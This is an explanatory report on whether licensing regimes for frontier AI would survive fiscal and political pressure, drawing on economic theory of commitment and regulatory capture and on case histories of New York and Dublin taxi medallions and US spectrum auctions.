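# How durable are licensing regimes for frontier AI under fiscal and political pressure?

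## What a licence for frontier AI would be, and how licensing regimes give way

A licence, or permit, is official permission to do something that is otherwise illegal. Governments license surgeons, taxis, radio transmitters, nuclear reactors and arms exports. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and some AI companies have proposed licences for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Parts of a licensing regime already exist in the United States, which has required export licences for advanced AI chips and in June 2026 required licences for two AI models. Bills in Congress would create a licence by statute.

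Even a wise licensing regime for frontier AI might not last, because governments that require permits come under pressure to sell them, exempt favoured firms or relax the rules.

### How a licence differs from other rules

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) define licensing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* as authorising an activity "that is otherwise legally prohibited". An official must review and approve the application before the applicant may start.

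Unlike a standard, disclosure duty, tax or ban, a licence lets the state approve one applicant and refuse another before either has acted. That discretion also means a government can sell its approval. A standard tells a firm how to act, for example by requiring it to cut its training systems off from the live internet. The firm can start work without permission, and a regulator fines it later if it broke the rule. A disclosure duty requires the firm to report what it does. A tax makes the activity more expensive but leaves the decision to the firm. A ban stops the activity in advance, but for everyone.

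A rule can work as a licence without being called one. Guha and colleagues point out that American pesticide "registration" is in effect a licence, because the Environmental Protection Agency weighs costs and benefits before it approves a product. Something similar could happen with AI. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, surveyed the proposals in circulation that November and found incident reporting, security requirements, independent testing and mandatory insurance, none of which requires permission. Another proposal would have laboratories evaluate their internal models before using them to build successors. Lorica asks who would decide that a model is safe enough for that work. If a government agency did, the requirement would in effect be a licence.

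### Where a licence could apply

The supply chain for frontier AI runs from chips to data centres to training runs to finished models, and a government could require a licence at any of these stages.

- Chip export. In October 2022 the United States began to require a licence to send its most advanced AI chips to China.
- Chip ownership or cloud use. Microsoft's 2023 blueprint for AI regulation called for licences for the data centres that host large models.
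- A training run. A developer would need a permit before starting any run above a set amount of compute, the computing power used to train or run a model.
- A model's release. A developer would have to show that a finished model meets safety standards before offering it widely, much as a drug company does before it sells a medicine.

A licence can also apply to the company. A 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required dominant platforms to hold one, and defined dominance by users and sales.

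Each point at which a licence could apply has its own weakness. Inspectors can count chips, but chips have many uses, so a licence to own them reveals little about what the owner will do with them. A release licence applies to the model itself, but a model is a file, and nobody can recall it once thieves or leakers have copied it. The model is also hard to test against a fixed standard. Guha and colleagues note that general-purpose models have no single intended use for a test to imitate, and that developers update them often, so a regulator must decide which updates need fresh approval. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), raise related doubts about copying drug approval, because the regulated product is hard to define and the harms are too uncertain for anyone to assign them sensible probabilities.

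### The 2023 proposals and the first objections

The idea of licensing frontier AI reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He proposed an agency "that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away (Hendrix, *Transcript: Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI*, 2023). Altman said a compute threshold would be easiest and could move up or down as algorithms improved, but he would have preferred one based on capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. Senator Graham compared the scheme to the licensing of nuclear power plants. Christina Montgomery of IBM resisted a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI.

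In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues) set out the fullest early version of the proposal to license frontier AI. It separated a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one. It argued for a development licence because a model can do damage before release, if someone steals it or the developer uses it internally. Such a licence might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training begins. One precedent is the American requirement for special certification to test an experimental aircraft. But the paper reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and warned that premature action could "risk ossification".

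In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, a short outline for legislation. It proposed that an independent body license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models on condition that they maintained risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. It also called for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, evidently to keep the regulator from becoming lenient.

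The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had already objected in June, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious developers would ignore the rule, so enforcement would depend on monitoring data centres, and that this monitoring would become more intrusive as costs fell. Training an image classifier to a given level of performance became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, then among the best open language models, took 384 chips and 60 days to train, or about 553,000 chip-hours, which would cost roughly $800,000 at the lowest cloud price they cite. They concluded that a licence would "at most, buy a few years of time", while concentrating the industry in a few firms and giving those firms more influence in policy debates.

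The two complaints are somewhat at odds, because a rule that nobody can enforce would not keep competitors out. Both can hold if law-abiding firms comply and covert ones do not. The argument from cost is strongest against a licence fixed at one level of capability, and weaker against one that follows the frontier, where Kapoor and Narayanan grant that training is expensive. A few years may also be worth having, depending on what people do with them.

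### What it means for a regime to last

A licensing law can stay on the books after it has stopped controlling anything, so its durability depends on three things: whether the law stays in force, whether it still covers the activity, and whether officials can still refuse permits or attach conditions in practice. For example, a law that requires a permit for training runs above a fixed amount of compute may stay in force but lose coverage, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. If the agency approves every application, the regime fails the third test even if it passes the first two. That failure is the hardest to see from outside, since the refusal rate may be low because the regulator is weak or because developers with no chance of approval don't apply.

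A US regulator would probably find it easier to refuse a developer's first permit than to revoke an existing one. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines how US courts might treat model licensing and concludes that procedural due process requires the government to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. Once the developer has that interest, the government must follow a fair procedure before taking it away.

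Regimes give way in four ways.

- Selling: the government grants permits for money, as the United States did when it tied licences for AI chips bound for China to a share of the sales revenue.
- Waiving: the government exempts named parties, as American presidents did in the 1990s when they cleared particular satellites for launch on Chinese rockets.
- Loosening: the government relaxes the rule for everyone, as it did each time it raised the computer speed above which American exporters needed a licence.
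- Bypassing: the activity moves outside the rule, as it did when ride-hailing cars began to carry New Yorkers without taxi medallions.

Payment undermines a licensing regime when it buys an approval that the regulator would otherwise have refused on safety or security grounds. Other payments can be legitimate. A user fee charges applicants for the regulator's work, and an auction may be a sensible way to allot a scarce good. Loosening a regime can also be right, because a computer that only weapons laboratories owned in one decade may be common in offices in the next, when requiring a licence for it no longer protects anything.

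### Why governments are tempted

A government that grants a permit receives the revenue in its current budget, while any harm that a refusal would have prevented comes later, perhaps under another government. Officials who refuse permits get little credit because people don't see the accidents they prevent.

Lobbying pushes in the same direction, because the licence applicants are few and each has a lot at stake, while the risk is spread thinly across the public. ProMarket (2021) traces the standard explanation to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a small group of producers can organise more easily than many scattered consumers.

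Rivalry with other states gives governments another respectable reason to give in, since they can argue that refusing would help a competitor. Graham warned at the 2023 hearing that the United States would "never quite get this right" without doing something about China. When Altman returned to the Senate two years later, Fortune (2025) contrasted his earlier call for a licensing agency with his new request for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

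### The commitment problem

Even without these pressures, a government could break its word. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, proved this for a government that wants only the public's welfare. Their simplest model has two periods. The government chooses a policy in each, π₁ and π₂, and private parties make decisions x₁ and x₂. Welfare S depends on all four. The private parties' first decision, x₁, depends partly on what they expect π₂ to be.

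By the second period x₁ is in the past. A government choosing afresh picks the π₂ that satisfies

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

where X₁ and X₂ are the functions that describe how private decisions respond to policy. A government that could bind itself at the start would instead satisfy

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0

The added term accounts for how expecting π₂ changed what people did earlier. A government deciding in the second period ignores this term, so it chooses a worse policy overall unless the term happens to be zero.

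Their example is a flood plain where nobody should build. If the government would never pay for dams, rational people would not live there. But people know that once the houses are built, protecting them will be the government's best remaining option, so they build, and the army's engineers then build the dams.

A developer that expects the regulator to refuse a licence to any model that fails its safety tests will spend money on safety during training. But once the model exists, the training costs are sunk, customers are waiting, and even a conscientious regulator may prefer to approve it with a mild condition. The developer can foresee this and spend less on safety from the start.

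Licences that ration a scarce good have the reverse problem, which resembles Kydland and Prescott's second example, patents. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to withdraw the patent protection that encouraged it. Likewise, a city that has sold permits on the promise that they will stay scarce can gain by issuing more.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), stressed that the problem arises even without unforeseen shocks or conflict between government and citizens. The remedy is institutions that make promises hard to break, and the academy traces the central-bank reforms of the 1990s to this research. An independent licensing body would be the nearest equivalent for frontier AI. Rules can still change under this argument. Altman's threshold could change as algorithms become more efficient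 without breaking a promise, provided that the formula for changing it was set in advance.

### Stigler's theory of who wants the rule

Kydland and Prescott assume a benevolent government, but the economist George Stigler did not. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he wrote that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry", which designs and runs it mainly for its own benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase.

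Stigler argued that an industry with political power would rather have control over entry than cash, because cash would attract newcomers who would share it. American oil import quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners as much. The extra income that permit holders earn because others are excluded is called a scarcity rent. Quota holders keep this rent, which would have gone to the treasury under a tariff.

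How a treasury collects money from licensing affects how the regime weakens under pressure. A treasury that sells a fixed number of permits gains from keeping them few, because scarcity holds up the price, whereas one that takes a percentage of the licensee's sales gains from approving more sales. The second arrangement is more dangerous when the licence exists so that the government can refuse approval.

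Stigler's evidence was suggestive. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for interstate certificates while the number of licensed carriers fell. He also compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were higher where farmers owned more trucks, where railways ran longer hauls and so faced less competition from trucks, and where more roads had a good surface. Those three factors accounted for half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This shows that interest groups influenced the rules in one industry, but it falls well short of establishing a general law of regulation. An anniversary essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article.

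The theory that industries seek regulation to keep out competitors fits AI better in a milder form. Conversable Economist (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's view that a rule, such as drug approval, may improve safety on balance and still favour large firms, which absorb compliance costs more easily. A frontier licence could likewise protect both the public and the leading laboratories. *Frontier AI Regulation* had six lead authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. But Altman seems to have dropped his request for a licence within two years, which an industry determined to get a barrier to entry would be unlikely to do. Incumbents may prefer to have no licence at all, even if they would choose one over open competition.

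Stigler also saw that some activities are hard to control. He mentioned domestic service, where policing entry is impractical, and bus companies, which cannot stop people from sharing cars. Cheap training runs would be hard to control too.

### What older licences can show

No government has run a general licence for frontier AI for long enough to test it, so the evidence has to come from licensing in other fields. Guha and colleagues observe that governments usually license either to maintain minimum quality or to deal with scarcity. Taxi medallions and spectrum licences deal with scarcity, though cities created the shortage of taxis by law, while spectrum is scarce because transmitters interfere with each other. Occupational licences screen people for competence, and permits for reactors and offshore wells screen for the risk of a disaster. Export licences for computers, encryption and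 satellites were meant to keep useful technology from rivals, but exporters could point to foreign competitors ready to make the sale.

A rationing licence often has a market price, and a falling price is an early sign that the activity is moving elsewhere. Screening licences give no comparable early sign, so their weakening may stay hidden until a reactor fails or a well blows out.

A frontier AI licence would mainly screen applicants, so its closest parallels in purpose are licences for reactors and wells. Export licences are closest in subject, since they dealt with computing hardware and software that improved every year. But a limit on chips, or on the number of firms allowed to train large models, would create scarcity rents like those taxi medallion owners once enjoyed, and the recipients would have the same reason to defend them. These regimes are not a random sample, because historians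 and economists study them largely for the heavy pressure they faced. They can therefore be used to study how licences give way and what slowed the process, but not to estimate how often licensing regimes fail.

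## Taxi medallions in New York and Dublin

New York and Dublin both limited the number of taxi licences and let owners sell them. The licences later lost most of their value in both cities. New York never repealed its limit, but cars booked through phone apps took much of the business that the limit had protected. In Dublin, a court ruled against the limit in October 2000, and the government abolished it before the end of the year.

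### A fixed number of tin plates

In 1937, New York's Haas Act made it illegal to run a taxi without a medallion, a tin plate bolted to the hood. Unlicensed cabs had been crowding the streets. Officials made about 12,000 plates and sold them for $10 each, according to Brian Rosenthal's investigation for The New York Times, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Brian M. Rosenthal of The New York Times* (2020). Owners could resell medallions like any other asset, except that about half, the "independent" medallions, eventually had to belong to the person driving the cab.

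The city then issued no new medallions for almost sixty years. The law fixed their number at 11,787, according to Schaller Consulting's *Villain or Bogeyman*. In 2019, after the city had auctioned more over two decades, the New York City Council counted 13,587, only 15% more.

The prices below come from Rosenthal, except the last, which is the council's average for all medallions.

| Date | Price of a medallion |
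|---|---|
| 1937 | $10 |
| 1985 | $100,000 |
| 1997 | $200,000 |
| 2002 | $200,000 |
| 2006 | nearly $500,000 |
| 2008 | $600,000 |
| 2010 | nearly $700,000 |
| 2014 | more than $1 million |
| November 2019 | $164,518 |

### The city as seller and regulator

New York had taxed medallion resales at 5% since 1980. In 1996 and 1997 it began to auction new medallions, and raised about $85 million from 400 of them, according to court papers quoted in *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber* (Wyman, 2017). The sales grew under Michael Bloomberg, who became mayor in 2002 and faced a $3.8 billion budget gap. The city held 16 auctions between 2004 and 2014. Former staff told Rosenthal that officials held a series of small sealed-bid sales, with a minimum bid that kept rising, because they expected that format to raise the most money.

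From 2002 to 2014, New York City took in more than $855 million from medallion auctions and transfer taxes. About $359 million came from three auctions between November 2013 and March 2014, just before the market collapsed, according to Courthouse News' *AG Demands $810M for Inflating NYC Taxi Medallions*. The transfer tax also gave the city an interest in high resale prices, because it collected $50,000 on a $1 million resale. Mohammed Hoque, a driver who agreed to buy a medallion for $1 million in 2014, paid $50,000 up front and later learned that the payment had covered only the taxes.

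The Taxi and Limousine Commission regulated the trade, but it also ran the medallion sales and advertised them. Its chairman, Matthew Daus, wrote in a newsletter that medallions had "a long history as a solid investment with steady growth". One advertisement called them better than the stock market. Rosenthal found that the prices on the city's website were on average 13% higher than the real ones. Seven former employees said they had complained about the advertising, and the city eventually added a disclaimer that past performance did not guarantee future results. Daus said the advertisements were true at the time and that he had heard no complaints.

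While promoting medallions, the commission reduced its oversight of the people who traded them. In the 2000s it stopped requiring annual disclosures of finances and conflicts of interest; its press office later described the disclosures as "an onerous lift for us". It collected forms showing how buyers had financed their purchases but never analysed them. In 2010 Gary Roth, a policy analyst at the commission, warned in a report that drivers were taking on loans they could not afford and that the market could collapse. David Yassky, who became chairman that year, said he never saw the report. He had wondered about the prices but thought medallions might have been too cheap for decades. Andrew Murstein, who ran a company that lent to medallion buyers, described the city in 2011 as more or less a partner, "because they want to see prices go as high as possible".

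New York State's attorney general, Letitia James, accused the city of fraud in February 2020 and demanded $810 million for the drivers. Her notice of claim alleged that the city knew by 2011 that the price had "outstripped" the medallion's underlying value, but kept selling medallions. The mayor's spokeswoman called the investigation frivolous and said the administration had been cleaning up "the carelessness and greed of others". A notice of claim alone proves nothing, but Roth's report shows that at least some officials saw the danger four years before the crash.

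### How rent becomes a price

A medallion's price comes from the scarcity rent that the cap creates. Owners who don't drive collect the rent by leasing the medallion to someone who does. If the rent is R dollars a year, investors expect it to last indefinitely, and they want a yearly return of r, they will pay

P = R / r

At a 6% return, a medallion that yields $60,000 a year in rent is worth $1 million. If investors come to expect only $12,000 a year, the price falls to $200,000, even though the medallion carries the same legal rights.

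Buyers also allow for the risk that the government will end the scarcity. If they put the chance of that at q a year, the price becomes roughly R / (r + q), so a 4% yearly risk would cut the $1 million medallion to $600,000. The Cato Institute's *Should Taxi Medallion Owners Be Compensated* describes evidence of such a discount. In a 1994 article, its author and Richard Sansing of Dartmouth compared the lease and sale prices of New York medallions. At a 5% return, the lease income was worth $240,000, more than the sale price, and they attributed the gap to political risk. If they were right, investors in those years paid less because they knew the cap might not last.

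By 2014 buyers had become less cautious. Prices had risen fivefold in twelve years, while drivers' incomes, according to city records, had barely changed. Easier credit probably explains much of the rise. Rosenthal found that a typical buyer at the peak earned about $5,000 a month and paid about $4,500 of it to lenders. At 6% interest, $4,500 a month pays off a loan of about $405,000 over ten years, which was the upper end of what lenders had traditionally allowed. The same payment covers the interest on a loan of $900,000. Lenders moved towards interest-only loans in the 2000s, and by 2013 many buyers made no down payment at all.

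Some owners pushed prices up deliberately. Evgeny Freidman, who ran a large fleet, said he overpaid at city auctions so that the medallions he already held would be worth more.

### The transitional gains trap

*The Transitional Gains Trap* (Tullock, 1975) had described the position of late buyers decades earlier. Tullock asked why many government programmes that seem designed to help an industry leave the people in it no better off than anyone else. His answer was that the people in the industry when the programme starts receive the whole gain, because the price of entry rises to match the benefit. In the restatement of this argument in *Transitional gains and rent extraction* (Holcombe, 2019), later entrants pay that price and earn only a normal return on it. But they would lose heavily if the programme ended, so they defend it fiercely.

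Someone who bought a medallion for $10 in 1937 and sold it in 1985 received $100,000. The 1985 buyer paid that amount for an income worth about the same. New York's last buyers did worse than the theory predicts because they paid for rent they never received.

The trap makes a rationing licence hard to abolish, even for a government that regrets it. Buying back 13,587 medallions at $1 million each would have cost New York $13.6 billion, about sixteen times what it collected from auctions and transfer taxes between 2002 and 2014. Ending the cap without compensation would have ruined drivers who had bought their medallions from the city.

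Wyman (2013), in *Problematic Private Property*, attributes the medallion's long life to politics. Wyman argues against the view that property rights emerge because their benefits exceed their costs. In Wyman's account, governments create these rights and interest groups can keep inefficient ones alive, with the medallion as the main example. The theory fits the sixty-year freeze well. It also fits what happened to the law afterwards, since the owners kept the cap on the books, although they could not make it apply to their new competitors.

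### How app cars got round the cap

A medallion gave its owner the right to pick up passengers who hailed a cab on the street. Private-hire vehicles, including the sedans known as black cars, needed no medallion to carry passengers who had booked beforehand. The distinction mattered little as long as booking a ride meant telephoning a dispatcher and waiting.

The city itself had strengthened the private-hire trade. In the 1980s so many taxis were answering radio calls that people on the street struggled to find one. As Wyman recounts, the commission urged taxi owners to move their two-way radios into black cars, and then banned the radios from taxis. This helped people hailing on the street, but left booked rides largely to cars outside the cap. In 2011 the commission licensed Uber to operate a base, the dispatch office that a private-hire service needs.

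People could get a car through Uber's app almost as quickly as by hailing one on the street, but the city classed app requests as prearranged rides. Medallion owners argued in court that an electronic hail is still a hail and was therefore reserved for them. If they had won, Uber could not have operated as it did. Until a pilot programme began in 2013, the commission's rules on electronic devices barred medallion drivers from answering app requests. Uber's New York fleet grew from 7,000 cars to 16,000, and by March 2015 it was larger than the medallion fleet.

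Lawsuits over the medallions' lost value failed. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case brought by medallion owners and lenders. According to Justia's summary of *Progressive Credit Union v. City of New York* (2018), the court reasoned that medallion taxis and private-hire vehicles were not similarly situated, so the city could regulate them differently. The legal distinction that had let app cars avoid the cap also defeated the claim of unequal treatment. Owners elsewhere argued that their cities had taken their property without compensation. In a Milwaukee case, an appeals court ruled that a taxi permit is property but gives its holder no right to control substitutes such as Uber. As of early 2017, Wyman knew of no taxi owners who had won on that ground.

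New York had a large financial reason to defend the cap, because it had budgeted for $1.6 billion from medallion sales between 2015 and 2019. Gotham Gazette's *Hailing Higher Tax Revenue, City Lowers Expected Taxi Haul* reported that the city first expected $766 million from 550 medallions in a single year, then cut the figure by $506 million five months later. Officials called the original plan "very aggressive" and denied that the market was shaky. *Uber Could Take $500M Bite Out of City's Taxi Medallion Income* (Fanelli and Mays, 2015) reported that the city cut another $500 million from its four-year forecast in July 2015. Even so, WNYC's *Budget Watchdog Warns de Blasio on Taxi Medallion Money* (2017) found that the budget still included $1.2 billion from future sales, three years after the last auction.

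Despite the money at stake, the City Council rejected a limit on app cars in 2015. One reason may be that the city had already collected the auction money. It stood to lose future sales, while medallion buyers and their lenders bore the loss on existing medallions. This is the commitment problem Kydland and Prescott described.

In 2018 New York's city council passed a temporary cap on app cars. Eight drivers were known to have killed themselves that year, three of them medallion owners with overwhelming debts. The cap limited growth in the number of app cars but left those already on the road, and the average medallion was still worth only $164,518 in November 2019.

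### How much of the crash was Uber's doing?

Almost all the industry veterans Rosenthal interviewed, including many lenders, said that inflated prices and reckless loans would have caused a collapse even without Uber. His main evidence is that revenue per yellow cab had fallen by only about 10% since 2011, while medallion values had fallen by 90%.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because rent is what remains of the fares after paying for the driver, the car and the fuel. Suppose a cab takes $150,000 a year in fares and costs $90,000 to run, including the driver's pay. That leaves $60,000 in rent, which at a 6% return makes the medallion worth $1 million. If fares fall by 10% and costs stay the same, the rent drops by a quarter, to $45,000, and the medallion's price drops to $750,000. If fares fall by about a third, the rent drops to $12,000 and the price to $200,000.

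Estimates of the fall in taxi income lie on both sides of that figure. Quartz's *Who's to blame for the plight of the taxi driver* cites the city regulator's estimate that the average medallion driver's daily earnings fell 17%, from $263 in March 2014 to $219 in March 2019. The New York City Council found that average daily fares per taxi fell 52% between September 2013 and September 2019. Idle cabs may explain part of the gap, since they lower the fleet-wide average but not the earnings of drivers who are still working. Competition could have destroyed the rent by the council's measure even if lenders had played no part, whereas most of the fall was a bubble bursting by Rosenthal's measure. Investors also price in the rent they expect in future, so a medallion could lose value in 2014, well before most of the passengers had left.

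### Debts and relief

Lenders called in their loans as prices fell, and by 2019 more than 950 medallion owners had filed for bankruptcy, including 40% of those who bought at the February 2014 auction. Hoque had paid about $400,000 by the start of 2019 and still owed $915,000. The failure of credit unions that specialised in medallion loans cost the national credit union insurance fund more than $750 million, so some of the loss fell on people with no connection to taxis.

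Wyman's 2017 article generally opposed compensating medallion owners, because if governments cover investors' losses whenever the law or technology changes, investors will put too much money into assets that depend on the law staying the same. But Wyman thought fairness could justify paying drivers who owned a single medallion and were less sophisticated investors. Wyman argued that any help should come as money, because continued protection from competitors would make passengers pay for it.

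New York at first declined to fund a bailout. Debt relief in 2021 and 2022 went to borrowers, in line with Wyman's preference for money over protection, but only if their lenders agreed to take part. New York Focus' *‘I Don’t See No Future’* (2024) reported the drivers' union's estimate that 250 to 400 drivers remained outside the deal because their lenders had refused. Lorenzo Ponce, who had bought a medallion for $550,000 in 2009, still owed more than $400,000. Another lender offered a driver her medallion for $130,000 in cash; otherwise, she would still owe more than $200,000. The cash offer suggests that a medallion was still worth only a small fraction of its peak price in 2024.

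### Dublin abolishes its limit

Barrett's *Regulatory Capture, Property Rights and Taxi Deregulation* describes how Ireland restricted entry to the taxi trade from 1978 to 2000. As in New York, only taxis could pick up passengers on the street, while private-hire cars called hackneys took bookings by phone. The Irish Examiner's *Political push behind deregulation* reports that taxi owners helped to put up party posters and drove voters to the polls, and that politicians protected the trade in return. The owners' influence waned as the queues for taxis grew. In 1998 the Competition Authority called for an open market and compared owners who rented out their licences to "urban sharecroppers".

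The Irish government tried to add taxis without hurting the owners. In November 1999 it decided to offer every holder of a Dublin taxi licence a second one, and to issue 500 more to other applicants. The new licences would total some 3,100, according to InforMEA. Four hackney drivers whose applications for taxi licences had failed went to the High Court. Rodney Thom, an economist who gave evidence for them, said that a person holding two licences has no reason to compete with himself.

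The same case involved a local authority that had begun to sell permits at the market price. The judgment, Murphy (2000), records that the council in Dundalk, a town north of Dublin, planned to raise its number of taxis from 20 to 100 and charge £25,000 for a standard licence. The council took private licence prices into account when it set the fee, and the money was to go into its general fund. The hackney drivers argued that a fee should reflect only the cost of running the licensing system. Dundalk received 78 applications, 17 of them for wheelchair-accessible taxis at £5,000 each, and would have collected about £1.6 million if it had approved them all.

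On 13 October 2000 the court struck down the Dublin scheme, holding that the government could not limit licences in the interests of existing holders. Bertie Ahern, the Taoiseach (prime minister), called the ruling bad news for the public because the plan would have doubled the number of taxis in Dublin, according to The Irish Times' *Increase in taxi numbers likely due to ruling*. The government could have asked parliament for a new power to ration licences. Instead it issued regulations that opened the trade immediately and, as Irish Legal News' *Taxi drivers lose High Court challenge against liberalisation of licensing regulations* puts it, "effectively eliminated" the resale market.

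Taxi operators challenged the new rules and lost. By then Dublin had 2,000 new taxis, but the judge, Mr Justice Carney, remarked that they had not shortened the queues, according to The Irish Times' *Claim for compensation over taxi deregulation rejected*. The abandoned plan implies there were about 2,600 licence holders before, so the increase was roughly three-quarters.

Carney also rejected the claim that the rules should have included compensation. The Irish courts accepted that a taxi licence was property, but held that anyone who owned one did so knowing that the law might change. Taxi owners kept up the political pressure, and the government appointed a Taxi Hardship Panel and paid what Wyman calls "a limited amount of compensation". Years later three owners sued again, arguing that the value of their plates had fallen from almost €100,000 to practically nothing. They also lost. The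 Journal's *The government just avoided a €360 million payout over taxis* said the case could have cost the state €360 million in claims.

Dublin's limit on the number of taxi licences ended in 2000, and so did the economic rent it created, but taxis still needed a licence. Ireland brought back limits on taxi licences after the economic crisis of 2008.

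## Spectrum licences and auction revenue

A spectrum licence gives its holder the right to transmit on particular frequencies, in a particular area, for a set period, often with a limit on power. Licensing prevents the interference that occurs when two transmitters use the same frequency in the same area. Governments therefore cannot relieve a shortage of frequencies by issuing more licences, as Dublin could with taxis.

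In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses everyone except federal agencies to use radio spectrum. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, manages spectrum for federal agencies, including the armed forces. For most of the twentieth century the FCC gave its licences away. Since 1994 it has auctioned most new ones, and Congress has come to count on the money.

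### Free licences and what they cost

In the early 1920s the Commerce Department protected whichever station had used a frequency first. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1998) recounts that Herbert Hoover, then the commerce secretary, announced in July 1926 that he would stop enforcing this rule. For seven months stations encroached on each other's signals, and the Chicago Tribune had to go to a state court to protect its station, WGN. The Radio Act of 1927 then replaced first use with licences awarded in the "public interest", and rival applicants argued at hearings over who would serve that interest best.

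The winners paid no money for their licences. Hazlett argues that they instead gave politicians influence over programmes, which the First Amendment would otherwise have prevented, in return for protection from new competitors. By one estimate he cites, about 80% of the profits of VHF television stations came from licence rents. If Hazlett is right, a government can get something in return for permits without collecting any money.

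In the early 1980s the FCC had more than 1,400 mobile telephony licences to hand out, and hearings were slow, so Congress let it use lotteries. Firms known as application mills prepared the paperwork for anyone who wanted to enter, and the FCC received nearly 400,000 applications. Hazlett estimates that between $500 million and $1 billion was wasted on these applications. According to the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Federal Communications Commission's Spectrum Auction Authority* (2026), the FCC later told Congress that some winners had "no intention of providing service to the public" and wanted only to resell their licences.

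### Coase's case for selling

In 1951, Leo Herzel, a law student, proposed auctioning licences. The economist Ronald Coase developed the idea in a 1959 article on the FCC. The Supreme Court had reasoned in 1943 that the government must control broadcasting because only a limited number of stations could operate without interference. Coase answered that land, labour and capital are limited too, and that prices allocate them well enough. *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2009) examines his article in detail.

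Coase separated what a licence allows from who holds it. The government could define the rights so that stations did not interfere with each other, and then sell them to the highest bidder. He also wanted holders to be free to trade and adjust those rights. Suppose a station would gain $5 million a year by raising its power, while its neighbour would lose $3 million to interference. A fixed limit on power prevents the change. If the stations can bargain, the first can pay the second $4 million a year and both gain. Coase wrote that the aim of regulation "should be to maximize output", rather than to minimise interference.

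Broadcasters and communications experts dismissed the proposal, and Congress refused repeated requests for auctions from presidents of both parties. Congress finally authorised auctions in the 1993 budget law, expecting them to raise about $10 billion over five years, but it exempted broadcasters and licence renewals.

Congress also tried to stop auction revenue from influencing the FCC's judgement. Under *47 USC 309*, the FCC may not rely on expected revenue when it decides what a band of frequencies is for, or how to divide it into licences. It may consider revenue when it sets payment terms, but may not base them "solely or predominantly" on it. The FCC keeps what it needs to run the auctions and passes the rest to the Treasury, so a higher price does not enlarge its budget.

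### How the auction works

The FCC usually sells licences in a simultaneous multiple-round auction, which goes as follows.

1. Each bidder registers and pays a deposit, which limits how much spectrum it can bid for.
2. The FCC opens all the licences at once, each with a minimum price. In every round, bidders can bid on any licences they are eligible for.
3. After the round the FCC announces the highest bid on each licence and sets a slightly higher minimum for the next round.
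4. A bidder that bids on too little loses some of its eligibility, which discourages bidders from waiting to see what others do.
5. Bidding on every licence stays open until a round passes with no new bids. The whole auction then closes.
6. The FCC checks that the winners qualify, collects their payments and grants the licences.

Selling all the licences at the same time helps bidders who see them as substitutes. If the FCC sold two similar licences for Chicago one after the other, a company might pay $50 million for the first and then see the second sell for $30 million. With both on sale at once, bidders switch to the cheaper one until the prices are close. A company that wants licences for neighbouring cities can also see what the whole set will cost before it commits.

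The FCC's first auction, in July 1994, offered ten national paging licences. Bids passed $100 million in the first round, far more than people had generally expected, according to the Congressional Budget Office, and reached $617 million after 47 rounds. In its budget request for 2027, the FCC put total receipts from its auctions at more than $233.5 billion and the cost of running them at less than $2.8 billion. An auction in June 2026 brought in about $3.6 billion more, for a total of roughly $237 billion.

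### Auction receipts in the federal budget

The federal budget records auction proceeds as a reduction in spending. A bill that orders new auctions can therefore offset the cost of its other provisions, and Congress has regularly included the FCC's authority to hold auctions in budget and tax laws.

| Law | Auction authority until | Use of the proceeds or quota |
|---|---|---|
| Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1993 | 1998 | Recover part of the spectrum's value for the public |
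| Balanced Budget Act of 1997 | 2007 | Auctions become compulsory for most licences |
| Deficit Reduction Act of 2005 | 2011 | $7.363 billion for the Treasury's general fund |
| Middle Class Tax Relief and Job Creation Act of 2012 | 2022 | Deficit reduction and a network for emergency services |
| Budget law of July 2025 | 2034 | At least 800 megahertz to be auctioned |

When the authority to auction spectrum granted in 2012 ran out, Congress extended it four times, twice for only a week, and then let it lapse on 9 March 2023. Members of both parties wanted to renew it but disagreed about which frequencies to sell, and they had planned to use the proceeds for other spending. One bill set aside $14.8 billion for emergency call centres, $5 billion for broadband lines and $3.08 billion to help carriers remove Chinese equipment from their networks.

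The lapse lasted almost 28 months. Operators still needed licences to transmit, and they kept buying them from each other, so only the government's sales stopped. The FCC concluded that it could not even issue licences that bidders had won before the deadline, and Congress passed a separate law to release them.

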